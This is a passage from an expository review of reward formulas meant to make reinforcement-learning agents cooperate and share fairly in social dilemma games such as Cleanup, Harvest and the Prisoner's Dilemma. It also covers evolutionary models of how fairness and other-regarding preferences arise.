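The researchers then stopped these agents from learning and used them as partners for a new agent that learned from its given payoff alone. They tested this agent with partners it had not trained with, including ones that always cooperated, always defected or copied its last move. They scaled the scores in each test so that the worst agent in the comparison got 0 and the best got 1.

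In Stag Hunt, agents trained with SVO partners scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.86 for those trained with selfish partners. This gain is small for an experiment with three runs, but the difference in behaviour is clearer. The selfish partners had all learned to defect, so an agent trained with them also learned to defect. An agent trained with SVO partners met both cooperators and defectors, and learned to cooperate mainly with the cooperators. Having some partners that cooperated was enough for it to learn this without a social term in its own reward.

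SVO partners prepared the selfish learner less well than selfish partners did in both Chicken (0.70 against 0.75) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (0.74 against 0.78). The formula explains the Prisoner's Dilemma result. At 60° and 75°, the weighted sum makes cooperating the better move against any partner, so those agents had no reason to react to what their partner did. The selfish learner could exploit them without retaliation, and it learned to defect against everyone. In the mushroom game, the scores were almost equal (0.62 against 0.61), and selfish partners were better when training also included earlier, less skilled versions of them.

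### Altruism and fairness in one reward

In the 2020 experiments, altruistic agents produced a lot but shared it unequally, while agents that aimed at equal shares produced little but shared it well. Wei and colleagues tried to get both high production and equal sharing from one reward formula with two parameters. The parameter *a* is the weight an agent gives its own reward relative to the other agent's, and lowering ρ reduces the value of unequal outcomes. They trained pairs of agents in Cleanup, with ten runs for each kind of reward, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode. Their equality score runs from 0, when one agent takes everything, to 1, when both receive the same amount.

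| Reward | Collective return | Equality score | Cleaning actions per step | Runs in which both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 120 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both | 180 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 9 of 10 |

The pairs trained on the average of both rewards divided the apples less equally than the selfish pairs. In every run, one agent cleaned and the other ate, and their score of 0.06 corresponds to a split of about 97 to 3. These pairs cleaned nearly as much as the pairs with the combined preference but got far fewer apples, so sharing the work seems to have been more productive as well as more equal. The advantage depended on the setting. In an easier version of the game, both agents with the combined preference became cleaners in six of ten runs.

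Wei and colleagues then varied the two settings separately. Giving more weight to the other's reward made the agents clean more, until the weight on their own reward became very small and equality collapsed, much as it did among the uniform altruists. Lowering ρ, which strengthens the preference for fairness, made the agents divide both the apples and the work more equally but hardly changed how much they cleaned.

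Fairness mattered less in Harvest, where even selfish pairs had an equality score of 0.99. Agents restrained their harvesting mainly because of altruism. With groups of five, varying ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference. Setting it to −10 helped somewhat but did not stop the agents from depleting the orchard.

The comparison favours the combined formula in one respect, because the formula can produce rewards close to two of the baselines. It reduces to an agent's own reward when *a* is 1, and to the average of both rewards when *a* is 0.5 and ρ is 1. Wei and colleagues searched over both settings separately for each game, so the combined formula was unlikely to score below those baselines. This is not enough to explain a return of 310 against 180, but it does mean that the chosen settings describe what worked in each game and are not independent evidence of how much agents should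 care about others' rewards.

In both games the search ended at an *a* of 0.3, which gives the other's reward more than twice the weight of the agent's own. Treated as a plain weighted sum, this corresponds to an angle of about 67°. On the slider measure, even someone who always maximizes the total payoff scores at most 53°. Wei and colleagues needed agents more altruistic than such a person to get both members of a pair to the river.

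## Tests with unequal agents and hidden rewards

In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues and by McKee and colleagues, every agent had the same abilities, got the same reward for an apple and could see the others' smoothed rewards. Under those conditions, a gap in reward is a reasonable sign that an agent has taken too much or done too little. In two studies from 2026, Demir and colleagues made the agents unequal, and Mohamed and colleagues hid the rewards.

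### Five extra years

Demir and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma to explain the problem with unequal agents. The payoffs are years in prison, and one player has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence that player receives.

| Who cooperates | First offender | Repeat offender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 year | 6 years | 5 |
| First offender only | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Repeat offender only | 0 | 8 | 8 |
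| Neither | 2 | 7 | 5 |

Without a social term, the five years don't affect either player's choice, since defecting saves each player one year whatever the other does. But inequity aversion depends on the gap between the players' sentences, and the repeat offender has the longer sentence in every outcome. With an envy weight of α, this player's utility is −6 − 5α for mutual cooperation and −5 − 2α for defecting against a cooperator. Envy therefore raises the gain from defecting from 1 to 1 + 3α, whether the other player cooperates or defects.

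The first offender gets a shorter sentence than the other prisoner in every row. With a guilt weight of β, mutual cooperation is worth −1 − 5β to the first offender and defecting against a cooperator is worth −8β, so cooperating is better when β exceeds one third. The same threshold applies against a defector. In a symmetric dilemma, guilt gives a player no reason to cooperate with a defector, but here a first offender with β above one third does so and serves three years instead of two.

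Demir and colleagues consider this a wrong incentive because the social term encourages one player to exploit the other. Judged by sentence length alone, though, the outcome of 3 and 5 years is the most equal of the four and the best for the worse-off player. Mutual cooperation is better only for the first offender and in total years served (7 rather than 8).

The weighted-sum form of SVO would avoid the problem. If each player adds k times the other's payoff to their own, the five years cancel out of every choice, and both players cooperate once k passes one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons (which of two people is better off) from unit comparisons (how large one person's gain is compared with another's loss). A weighted sum needs only unit comparisons. Demir and colleagues tested only inequity aversion and the SVO penalty,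 which also need level comparisons.

### Unequal agents in Coins and Harvest

The tests used four games, with ten runs for each method. In Coins with unequal rewards, one player gets 0.5 for any coin and the other gets 1.5. When the other player takes a coin of its colour, the low-reward player loses 1 and the high-reward player loses 3, twice what each gets for a coin. In Harvest with unequal rewards, five of the ten agents get 0.5 per apple and five get 1.5. The beam in this version is the older kind, which removes its target from play, and the removal lasts 25 steps.

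The remaining two games give some agents a special power. In Harvest, five agents have a wider beam. In Coins, if one particular player takes the other's coin, only coins of that player's own colour appear for the next 25 steps. This power backfires among selfish players, because the other player then takes those coins.

In the Coins game with unequal rewards, selfish players took every coin they could and ended with an average return of zero. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, though less from the high-reward player. A 45° SVO penalty led to little cooperation.

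In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents stopped moving under inequity aversion, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because it gives an agent that is behind more reason to eat. Presumably the penalty varied so much with what the high-reward agents ate that the low-reward agents could not learn the value of their own actions.

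Under the SVO penalty, both types of agent fired the beam equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so the low-reward agents must have been targeting them. Removing a high-reward agent narrows the reward gap without raising anyone's reward. This is levelling down again, and the targets need not have overharvested.

Human experiments give no clear guide to how unequal players should behave. Demir and colleagues cite several in which disadvantaged players defected more, and one in which players with high rewards were especially unwilling to cooperate.

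### Three repairs

The first change is to compare agents by their position within their own range:

ê_i(t) = (e_i(t) − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where e_i(t) is agent i's smoothed reward, and min_i and max_i are the lowest and highest values it has had so far. As Demir and colleagues specify, the rescaled values enter only the social term, so agents still receive their full given payoffs.

In the prison game, each player's four outcomes become 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, from best to worst. Both players are at 0.67 under mutual cooperation, so the gap disappears. For the repeat offender, cooperating with a cooperator is worth −6 and defecting is worth −5 − β, so cooperation is better once β passes 1. The first offender has the same threshold. Against a defector, either player still gains 1 + α by defecting. This is the ordinary symmetric dilemma, with mutual cooperation and mutual defection as its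 two equilibria. (Without the prior conviction, unscaled inequity aversion would need a β of only one third. Rescaling shrinks a gap of three years to 1, so the weight has to be three times as large.)

The second change multiplies the social weights by a number that depends on the type of agent, so that some have heavier duties than others:

| Game | Type of agent | Multiplier, inequity aversion | Multiplier, SVO |
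|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Low reward | 4 | 2 |
| | High reward | 12 | 6 |
| Coins, unequal powers | Standard | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| | Special power | 8 | 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low reward | 4 | 1 |
| | High reward | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harvest, unequal beams | Standard | 4 | 1 |
| | Wide beam | 6 | 1.5 |

The third change removes the need for an agent to see all the others at once. Each agent keeps a record of how the others are doing. It updates an agent's entry when that agent is in view, and otherwise copies the most recent entry held by an agent it can see. This limits how far agents can see but does not really hide rewards, because the agents pass on true reports and never have to infer a reward.

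With all three changes, inequity-averse players in Coins with unequal rewards learned to take only their own coins. In Harvest, the low-reward agents went back to harvesting, and under SVO they stopped singling out the high-reward agents. Agents with wide and standard beams also became more alike in returns and cooperation rates, whereas plain inequity aversion had widened the gap between them.

Demir and colleagues tested the three changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types of agent had similar reward ranges, so rescaling affects both about equally and the multipliers probably contributed more.

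The multipliers are also the hardest part to justify. Demir and colleagues argue that advantaged agents owe more, and that agents whose actions have larger effects owe more. In Coins with unequal rewards, these principles conflict. If the low-reward player takes the other's coin, it gains 0.5 and the other loses 3. The owner would have gained 1.5 by taking the coin, so the pair ends up 4 worse off than if the owner had taken it. If the high-reward player takes the other's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1. The pair gains 0.5, the same as if the owner had taken it. Only the low-reward player therefore reduces the collective return by taking the other's coins, but the high-reward player has three times the duty.

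### What rescaling leaves out

Rescaling removes the five extra years from the comparison, and whether that is fair depends on why they were added. If the repeat offender committed the earlier crime, the first offender arguably should not share the punishment for it. If the police invented the crime, one might want the luckier player to share the burden, and an outcome of 3 and 5 years looks better than 1 and 6. The payoffs are identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only payoffs cannot distinguish them.

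Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, in which people who earn more contribute more. Rescaling alone is closer to a flat rate. If every agent gives up a tenth of its range, all agents remain equal on the rescaled measure, even though one may have three times the reward of another. Only the multipliers add a progressive element, by giving agents with higher rewards a greater duty to contribute.

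Rescaling doesn't always restore symmetry either. It does so exactly when adding a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive constant, gives the other player's payoffs, as in the prison game. Demir and colleagues use a 2007 game by Gary Charness and colleagues as an illustration. One player's payoffs run from 2 to 13 and the other's from 2 to 15, and mutual cooperation gives them 10 and 13. The rescaled values are 0.73 and 0.85, so two fully cooperative players still count as unequal.

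A scale from 0 to 1 over all the alternatives has a deeper problem, which economists have known about since Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that the scale changes when someone adds or removes an alternative that nobody would choose. Suppose the repeat offender could also attack a guard and serve 20 years. This player's range now runs from 5 to 20 years, so 6 years is worth 0.93 on the scale and 8 years 0.8. At mutual cooperation, the repeat offender appears to be ahead of the first offender by 0.27. If the first offender defects, the gap narrows to 0.2, so the social term again gives the first offender an extra reason to defect. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber have proposed instead that an extra unit of income should count the same for everybody at a poverty line. This replaces the extremes with a reference point that somebody has to defend on moral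 grounds.

The trained agents have a further problem. Each agent's range comes from the rewards it has had, not those it could have had, so rescaling treats a deprived agent as if it had modest needs. For example, an agent whose smoothed reward peaked at 8 and now stands at 4 has a rescaled value of 0.5. An agent that rivals have kept out of the orchard, and that has just eaten its first apple, is at the top of its range and has a value of 1. The second agent incurs the penalty for being ahead, even though its smoothed reward is a quarter of the first agent's.

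### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

Mohamed and colleagues object that a reward is private information. People can watch somebody eat an apple, but they don't receive a number for how good it was. Rival manufacturers have no reason to make their self-driving cars report their objectives to one another.

In this method, each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, action and next observation. It then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate the reward it would have received in that agent's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in an otherwise standard social term.

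The agents still have a lot of information, since each one receives every agent's observations and actions during training. In the main tests, an apple is also worth 1 to every agent, so an agent can use a model of its own reward to estimate everyone else's. In Cleanup, the estimates correlated with the true rewards at 0.98 to 0.99.

With these estimates, an agent can either add the social term to its reward, as in the earlier experiments, or adjust its policy directly, becoming more likely to repeat an action after which the others did better than it expected. Mohamed and colleagues also tried a look-ahead, which adds the agent's own forecast of future reward from the other agent's position, so a cleaner gets credit for apples that are about to grow.

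### Who gains from cooperation

The table shows Cleanup with five agents. Selfish agents had a collective return of 248, of which the poorest received 5.

| Social term | Return, true rewards | Poorest agent | Return, estimates | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' average added | 1,530 | 0 | 1,286 | 83 |
| SVO, weighted sum | 1,405 | 5 | 1,205 | 84 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | 1,353 | 252 |

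When purely benevolent agents knew the true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. When inequity-averse agents had estimates of those rewards, each ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, not far above their equal share of 40%.

How the agents used the information mattered more than whether it was exact. In the first two rows, the agents with estimates used them to adjust their policies directly. When benevolent agents added the same estimates to their reward instead, the return was 1,512 and the poorest agent again received nothing, so inexact information does not by itself make agents fair.

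Only the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their return. Agents with true rewards did better in groups of three (820 against 664), but those with estimated rewards did much better in groups of seven, even without the look-ahead (1,069 against 345).

In Harvest with seven agents, benevolence raised the total number of apples collected but left the poorest agent with fewer. When benevolent agents used the others' true rewards, a single agent got about 560 of the 657 apples and the poorest got less than 1, while the poorest selfish agent got 28. When they used estimates of those rewards, the total was 416 and the poorest got 8.5. The poorest agent got the most, 31, in the control group that only rescaled each agent's own reward.

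Escape Room shows how far a social reward term helps with an unpleasant job. In a group of five, three agents must pull the lever in the same step, each taking a penalty of 1, to open a door that gives a reward of 10 to every agent standing at it. In successful groups, the same three agents pulled the lever each time while the same two left through the door.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a ledger of every agent's estimated returns over past episodes, so that an agent that had been ahead got less reward for its own gains. With the ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever-pulling in all eight runs, and the worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode instead of losing 1. The collective return fell from 17 to 13.1 because the agents did not coordinate. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, apparently independently, so exactly three pulled together in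 only 18% of episodes. More information about who had pulled the lever in the past barely helped. The agents had become willing to share the lever-pulling, but the fairness term did not produce a norm of taking turns, which requires a rule about whose turn it is.

The look-ahead also failed when agents in Cleanup saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares. Inequity-averse agents with estimates collected nothing with the look-ahead and 111 without it. Agents with true rewards collected nothing with it and 573 without it. They knew the others' past rewards accurately, but had to forecast the others' prospects, which depended on parts of the map they couldn't see. They apparently reacted to leads that did not exist. Benevolent agents that used estimates to adjust their policies still collected about 1,280.

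### Judging others by one's own tastes

If agents want different things, the model no longer estimates the other's reward. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. Each agent then counts everyone's apples at the value it places on its own, so it is in effect comparing numbers of apples. This changes the standard from equal rewards to equal resources.

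The difference is easiest to see with a fixed harvest of 1,000 apples:

| Standard | Apples for each high-value agent | Apples for each other agent | Total reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apples | 200 | 200 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Equal rewards | 125 | 250 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Largest total | 500 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) describes the same pattern in general terms. Maximising total utility favours agents whose utilities are scaled up the most, while prioritising the worst off favours those whose utilities are scaled down the most.

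The agents with estimates again shared more evenly. The poorest agent received 101 instead of 1 under benevolence, 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion, and 121 instead of 16 under the weighted sum. But under every method, even when the agents knew the true rewards, the high-value agents got about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the reward.

Mohamed and colleagues kept the weights they had chosen when all agents valued apples equally, and those weights may have been too weak for agents to act on the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't show whether judging others by their own tastes misleads agents.

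Their main measure of fairness, Nash welfare, also favours one of these standards, since it is highest for the equal split of apples that agents with estimates would aim for. It is based on the product of the agents' returns and, as Aziz notes, does not depend on anyone's scale. Doubling one agent's valuation doubles the product for every possible division, so the same division remains the best. Their version adds 1 to each return before multiplying, but this makes little difference with hundreds of apples.

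Using one's own tastes has a respectable basis in economics, where a division is called envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Each person judges both shares by their own preferences, so nobody has to know how much pleasure an apple gives somebody else. An agent also cannot get more by exaggerating how much it loves apples.

An agent's model of its own reward works less well as a guide to helping others. An agent that enjoyed cleaning would conclude that the agents stuck cleaning the river were doing fine, and one that loved apples would press them on an agent that wanted something else. Mohamed and colleagues point out that such a model is no help when agents are rewarded for entirely different events. In such cases, a common scale may not exist. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that if people's preferences differ too much, no choice of utility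 functions gives them a shared unit.

### Choosing between standards

Rescaled fairness and self-referenced fairness would both divide the 1,000 apples equally if every agent could reach the same number. Their results differ when some agents can reach more apples than others. Suppose one agent can reach at most 100 apples and another 400. Under rescaling, they are equal when they have 50 and 200, because each has half of its maximum. Under self-referenced fairness, an agent judges both amounts by its own taste for apples, so it sees one agent with four times as much as the other. In the prison game, players who judged each other's sentences by their own dislike of prison would count all five extra years, and the incentive to defect would return.

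Each repair replaces equal rewards with a different ideal: equal shares of each agent's own range, heavier duties for the advantaged, or equal holdings as the judge values them. Behaviour alone cannot settle which is right. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) argues that the same evidence always fits several ways of comparing one person's welfare with another's. The choice between them need not be arbitrary, because one can give certain states of affairs moral significance or agree on an observable stand-in for welfare. Apple counts are one such stand-in. Setting everybody's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 is a disputed moral choice. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this is the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that it is unfair. Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* rejects his arguments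 that it is the only way.

Some practical considerations can narrow the choice. Agents that report their own rewards can exploit comparisons of raw rewards by exaggerating, which is one of the reasons Aziz gives for a common scale. Training runs can show that a term fails by its own standard, as when inequity aversion led low-reward agents to stop eating and fall further behind, but they cannot establish which standard is better, just as they cannot establish whether total return or equality is the better score.

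The most useful evidence would show whether people's judgements of unequal payoffs depend on why the agents differ. An experiment could present the same payoffs but attribute them to bad luck, an earlier offence, a greater need or a stronger preference. If people's judgements changed with the explanation, as the laboratory findings on merit and luck suggest, no function of rewards alone could match them, and a designer would have to give the agents information about the cause of their inequality.

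## Evidence from evolved rewards and selection models

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the social term themselves and set its weights by hand or by search. Selection might produce the term and its weights instead. If agents that preferred fairness collected more apples or money than selfish ones, and agents that collected more left more copies of themselves, the preference would spread without a designer supplying it. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Economists and philosophers have studied it in mathematical models since at least the early 1990s.

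### A reward network that evolves

Wang and colleagues built each agent from two parts. A policy network chooses the actions and learns in the usual way. A much smaller reward network computes the social term from the smoothed rewards of all five players:

social term = v₁ × max(w₁ · f + b₁, 0) + v₂ × max(w₂ · f + b₂, 0)

The list f holds the five smoothed rewards, with the agent's own always first. w₁ and w₂ are lists of five weights each, and the other letters are single numbers, so the formula has 14 adjustable numbers. With suitable values, one half of the formula responds when the agent is behind the others' average and the other half when it is ahead, which gives a rough version of inequity aversion. Other values give benevolence, spite or no social term.

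The numbers stay fixed while an agent learns and change only by evolution. The program keeps a population of 50 agents and runs 500 copies of the game at once, each with five players. Each agent learns from its given payoff plus its social term. After a burn-in period, the program starts copying the numbers of high-scoring agents over those of low-scoring ones, with small random changes. The score is a running average of apples minus fines, so a large social reward doesn't help an agent survive unless it also leads to more apples.

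Wang and colleagues varied who had a reward network, how the program formed groups, and what decided which networks it copied:

| Reward network | Groups | Networks copied for | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | – | 0 | About 400 |
| One per agent | Random | The agent's own return | No better | Moderately better |
| None | Sorted by cooperativeness | – | No better | No better |
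| One per agent | Sorted by cooperativeness | The agent's own return | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five players | Random | The group's return | Very high | Very high |

The failure in the second row occurs because an agent that cleans the river makes apples grow for four others, which may not clean. The eaters outscore the cleaner, so the program copies the eaters' networks. When the program groups cooperative agents together, a cleaner also eats apples that grow because others clean. But agents without a social term did no better in sorted groups, presumably because they still had no reason to clean.

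In the last row, all five players in an episode use the same reward network, so none can gain from having a more selfish network than the others. These groups did as well as the hand-designed inequity-averse agents of 2018.

The evolved networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights (v₁ and v₂) ended up near zero, so only half of the formula had much effect. Wang and colleagues interpret this result as a simple liking for other agents' rewards. In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs, which they think helped stop agents from taking too many apples.

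The evolved input weights tended to be positive. Inequity aversion compares an agent's own reward with the others', so their weights must have opposite signs, whereas a single unit with positive input weights treats everyone's rewards alike. The Cleanup term is therefore closer to the weighted-sum form of SVO than to inequity aversion, although the network could have expressed either. This fits Mohamed and colleagues' later finding that simple benevolence produced more apples in Cleanup than inequity aversion did.

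### Where the designer's choice went

Wang and colleagues say their method solves these dilemmas "without handcrafting". The 14 numbers were not handcrafted, but the two versions that worked in both games each depend on a choice the researchers made outside the reward.

With shared networks, that choice is the selection criterion. The criterion is total welfare, because the program keeps the networks whose groups collect the most reward. Hughes and colleagues had rejected joint reward as a training signal, but here the program uses it to select reward networks. The procedure also automates what McKee and colleagues did by hand when they kept the penalty strength with the highest collective return. Unsurprisingly, selecting for the group's total in Cleanup produced reward networks that favored higher rewards for everybody. Equality was not part of the criterion, and it tended to be lower in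 Cleanup than in Harvest even when returns were high.

Wang and colleagues selected the shared networks only by collective return. A simple test would be to select them by the poorest player's return or by the equality score instead, keeping everything else the same. If the same social term evolved, the selection criterion would matter less than it seems to.

With sorted groups, the program chooses which networks to copy by the agent's own return, which is much closer to selection on given payoffs alone. The moral content enters through the sorting, because the researchers had to know which behaviour counts as cooperative in each game and write a separate rule for it. The program ranked agents in Cleanup by how many steps they had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the average. The Harvest rule is crude, because an agent that is poor through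 bad luck or heavy fines counts as cooperative. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such honest signals are not normally available in these games, which is why they tried shared networks.

The run with one network per agent and random groups is the fairest test of whether given payoffs produce a social term unaided. It failed in Cleanup and partly succeeded in Harvest. These results come from one algorithm with a population of 50, so they don't show that unaided selection always fails, but they are what one would expect from evolutionary theory.

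Later work on these games has mostly gone back to terms that researchers write themselves, such as the combined formula by Wei and colleagues. By contrast, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the program that all agents follow, guided by either a single reward figure or several social measures. The researcher chooses which scores the language model sees, and no social term evolves. The paper calls this choice "feedback engineering", a term that would also fairly describe the shared-network experiment.

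### The indirect evolutionary approach

Mathematical models are simpler than training runs, so it is easier to tell which assumption produces which result. Most models of how preferences evolve use the indirect evolutionary approach, which *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) traces to a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. Agents play a game, and each maximises its effective payoffs, which reflect its own preferences. Preferences then become more common if their holders earned higher given payoffs, such as money or food.

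A preference is evolutionarily stable if a population that has it can resist a few newcomers with any other preference. According to the survey by Alger and Weibull, selfishness is stable (against any preference that leads to different behaviour) when three conditions hold together:

- Agents can't see one another's preferences.
- They meet at random.
- The population is very large.

Under these conditions, a few newcomers almost always meet selfish residents, who can't recognise them and so treat them like anyone else. When opponents' behaviour doesn't respond to an agent's preferences, the agent can't do better than to maximise its own payoff. The result explains why random groups and separate networks were such a poor setting for a social term in Cleanup. The other models in this literature drop one of these conditions or change how agents play.

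### Hidden preferences and assortative matching

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) assumed that agents cannot see each other's preferences but meet agents who share their own more often than chance would predict. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that an agent with a rare preference meets another agent who has it, minus the probability that an agent without the preference meets one who has it. If a fifth of all pairs consist of people who learned their values from the same teacher, and the rest form at random, σ is 0.2.

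Alger and Weibull put almost no limits on which preferences could compete. The one that stands out as stable has this form:

(1 − κ) × (payoff from doing x when the other does y) + κ × (payoff if both did x)

The first part is self-interest. The second is the payoff a player would get if everyone acted the same way, so Alger and Weibull compare it with Kant's categorical imperative. The weight κ is the degree of morality, and their main result is that selection favours a κ equal to σ. With random matching, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable again.

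In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier (with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0), agents of this kind never cooperate if assortment σ is below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 2/3 they cooperate with probability (4σ − 1) / (1 + σ), which is two-thirds when σ is one half. Above 2/3 they always cooperate.

This preference is moral in some sense, but it isn't inequity aversion. Alger and Weibull apply it to a dictator game in which a coin toss decides who gets 11 and who gets 1, and the richer player may give some away. With logarithmic utility, an agent with a κ of 0.5 gives 3, and one with a κ of 1 gives 5, which leaves both players with 6. They point out that the equal split comes from risk aversion rather than fairness, because before the coin toss each player would like insurance against getting 1.

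The two motives lead to different choices when giving makes the outcome less equal. In an experiment by Charness and Rabin, about half the participants chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each. Some may have been returning a favour, since the design allowed for that. Someone averse to inequity would never make this choice, because it gives them less money and puts them behind the other person. In Alger and Weibull's model, a κ of about 0.15 is enough to produce it.

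Selection thus produces a moral preference from given payoffs, without anyone choosing its form. But the model takes σ as given, so it does not explain why like meets like. Alger and Weibull offer several causes, such as dealing mainly with relatives, neighbours or people of the same religion, none of which requires anyone to care about fairness.

### Visible preferences

If agents can see one another's preferences, selfishness is unstable in nearly every game, because a visible preference can change how others behave. In a Prisoner's Dilemma example from Alger and Weibull's survey, newcomers who are willing to cooperate with each other but defect against selfish residents earn as much as the residents when paired with them and more when paired with each other, so they spread.

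When agents can see each other's preferences, selection doesn't always favour nice ones. In a game of Hawk and Dove, two hawks get −1 each, a hawk gets 4 against a dove, and two doves get 2 each. A selfish agent plays dove if it can see that its opponent will insist on playing hawk. In the survey's example, the population settles at ten of these committed hawks for every three selfish agents.

Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, applied the approach to inequality aversion. Their agents meet at random, know each other's preferences, and play either an ultimatum game or a dictator game, with equal chances of either role. In the dictator game, an agent that cares enough about inequality to share keeps less than one that doesn't, so selection removes any aversion strong enough to affect behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the proposer knows how strongly the responder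 dislikes getting the smaller share and has to offer enough to avoid a rejection. Responders with a strong aversion therefore get better offers, and the aversion spreads.

How far inequity aversion spreads depends on the formula used to represent it. If each extra bit of advantage bothers a proposer less than the one before, selection stops at a 75 to 25 split. If each extra bit bothers the proposer more, the aversion keeps growing and offers approach half. Both formulas are reasonable ways to represent a dislike of inequality, and Güth and Napel had to choose between them before selection could start.

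They then required agents to use the same weight in both games. With the first formula, the split in the ultimatum game is still 75 to 25, and dictators still give nothing. With the second, dictators begin to share only if at least about 80% of encounters are ultimatum games. Below that share, dictators keep everything and proposers in the ultimatum game keep about 59%. A general sense of fairness can therefore evolve from bargaining and carry over to situations where it costs the agent money, but only if such situations are rare.

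When aversion to being behind and aversion to being ahead evolve separately, only aversion to being behind grows to a noticeable level. Güth and Napel tested this by adding a third player who receives a share but can't reject anything. In the long run, the proposer and the responder each get half and the third player gets nothing. The players evolve a readiness to resist bad treatment, and the equal split includes only those with the power to refuse.

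This result matches Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is stronger than guilt, but it doesn't explain why guilt exists at all. It also casts some doubt on whether selection would produce agents with the guilt term, which kept the river clean in the 2018 experiments.

### When thinking is expensive

Visible preferences work as commitments only if opponents respond to them. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, allow for agents that don't respond and simply take the same action against everyone. In their main game, each player chooses a number and receives

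own number × (c × other's number + m − own number)

where m is positive. If c is positive, a higher number helps the other player, and if c is negative, it does harm. Each agent with preferences values its own payoff plus some multiple of the other's. When all agents respond to each other's preferences, earlier work had shown that the stable multiple is c / (2 − c). This is one-third when c is 0.5, so agents are altruistic, and −0.2 when c is −0.5, so they are spiteful. An agent that visibly cares about the other's payoff picks a higher number, and the other does better by picking a higher number in return.

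Once players can use fixed actions, altruism and spite are no longer uniquely stable. Working out a best response also takes more effort than repeating an action. If this effort lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is the fixed action that two selfish players would choose.

The result changes again when agents play several games. An agent with fixed actions has to learn a separate action for each game, while an agent with a preference can apply it to all of them. If the penalty for each extra action is large enough, selection favors the preference. In simulations with two games, either altruism or spite evolved, depending on how common each game was and how strong its effects were. When one game had strong harmful effects and the other had only weak helpful effects, the whole population became spiteful even if the harmful game made up a small share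 of the games played.

The size of the cost is a weak point. DiGiovanni and colleagues set the cost of each extra action to roughly the lowest value at which the population almost always ended up with preferences, which was 100 to 200 times the cost of working out best responses. They concede that this might look unrealistically large. The simulations therefore show that such costs could explain altruism, but not that real costs do. They also suggest that reinforcement learning agents might develop preferences about others in the same way, since training often favours simple policies. That would require the agents to know one another's preferences, which agents in Cleanup and Harvest can at best infer from behaviour.

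### Competition inside the group

In *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (2013), Moritz Hetzer and Didier Sornette of ETH Zurich reach the stronger conclusion that evolution "inevitably favors a sense for fairness", in the form of aversion to being at an unfair disadvantage. Their simulated agents play a public goods game in groups of four. Each unit an agent contributes returns 0.4 units to every member, and each unit spent on punishment takes 3 units from the target.

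Each agent has a contribution level, a punishment rate and one of seven types that determine when it is dissatisfied. Only dissatisfied agents change their contribution level and punishment rate, by small random amounts. Agents of the type that eventually wins are dissatisfied if they contribute at least as much as the others on average and earn less, or contribute more and earn no more. Selfish agents are dissatisfied if they earn less than in the previous round. Agents that run out of wealth die, and newborn agents inherit a mixture of the survivors' traits, weighted toward richer survivors.

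The groups started with no contributions and no punishment. When all agents were of the winning type, they came to spend about a quarter of a unit on punishment for each unit by which someone else had contributed less. That is close to what people spent in three laboratory experiments, which none of the other six types matched. When Hetzer and Sornette had the winning type compete with each of the others in turn, it took over every time.

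The model matches human data impressively well, but its living cost offsets what an agent spends on punishment. In each round, an agent pays a living cost equal to the average profit in its group. Punishing costs the punisher 1 and the target 3, so the group's total profit falls by 4 and the average by 1. As long as the average stays above a small minimum, the living cost also falls by 1 for everybody, which exactly refunds the punisher and leaves the target 2 worse off and the two bystanders 1 better off each. Hetzer and Sornette report much the same results under two other rules for who dies, but they list success relative to one's own group among the model's basic assumptions.

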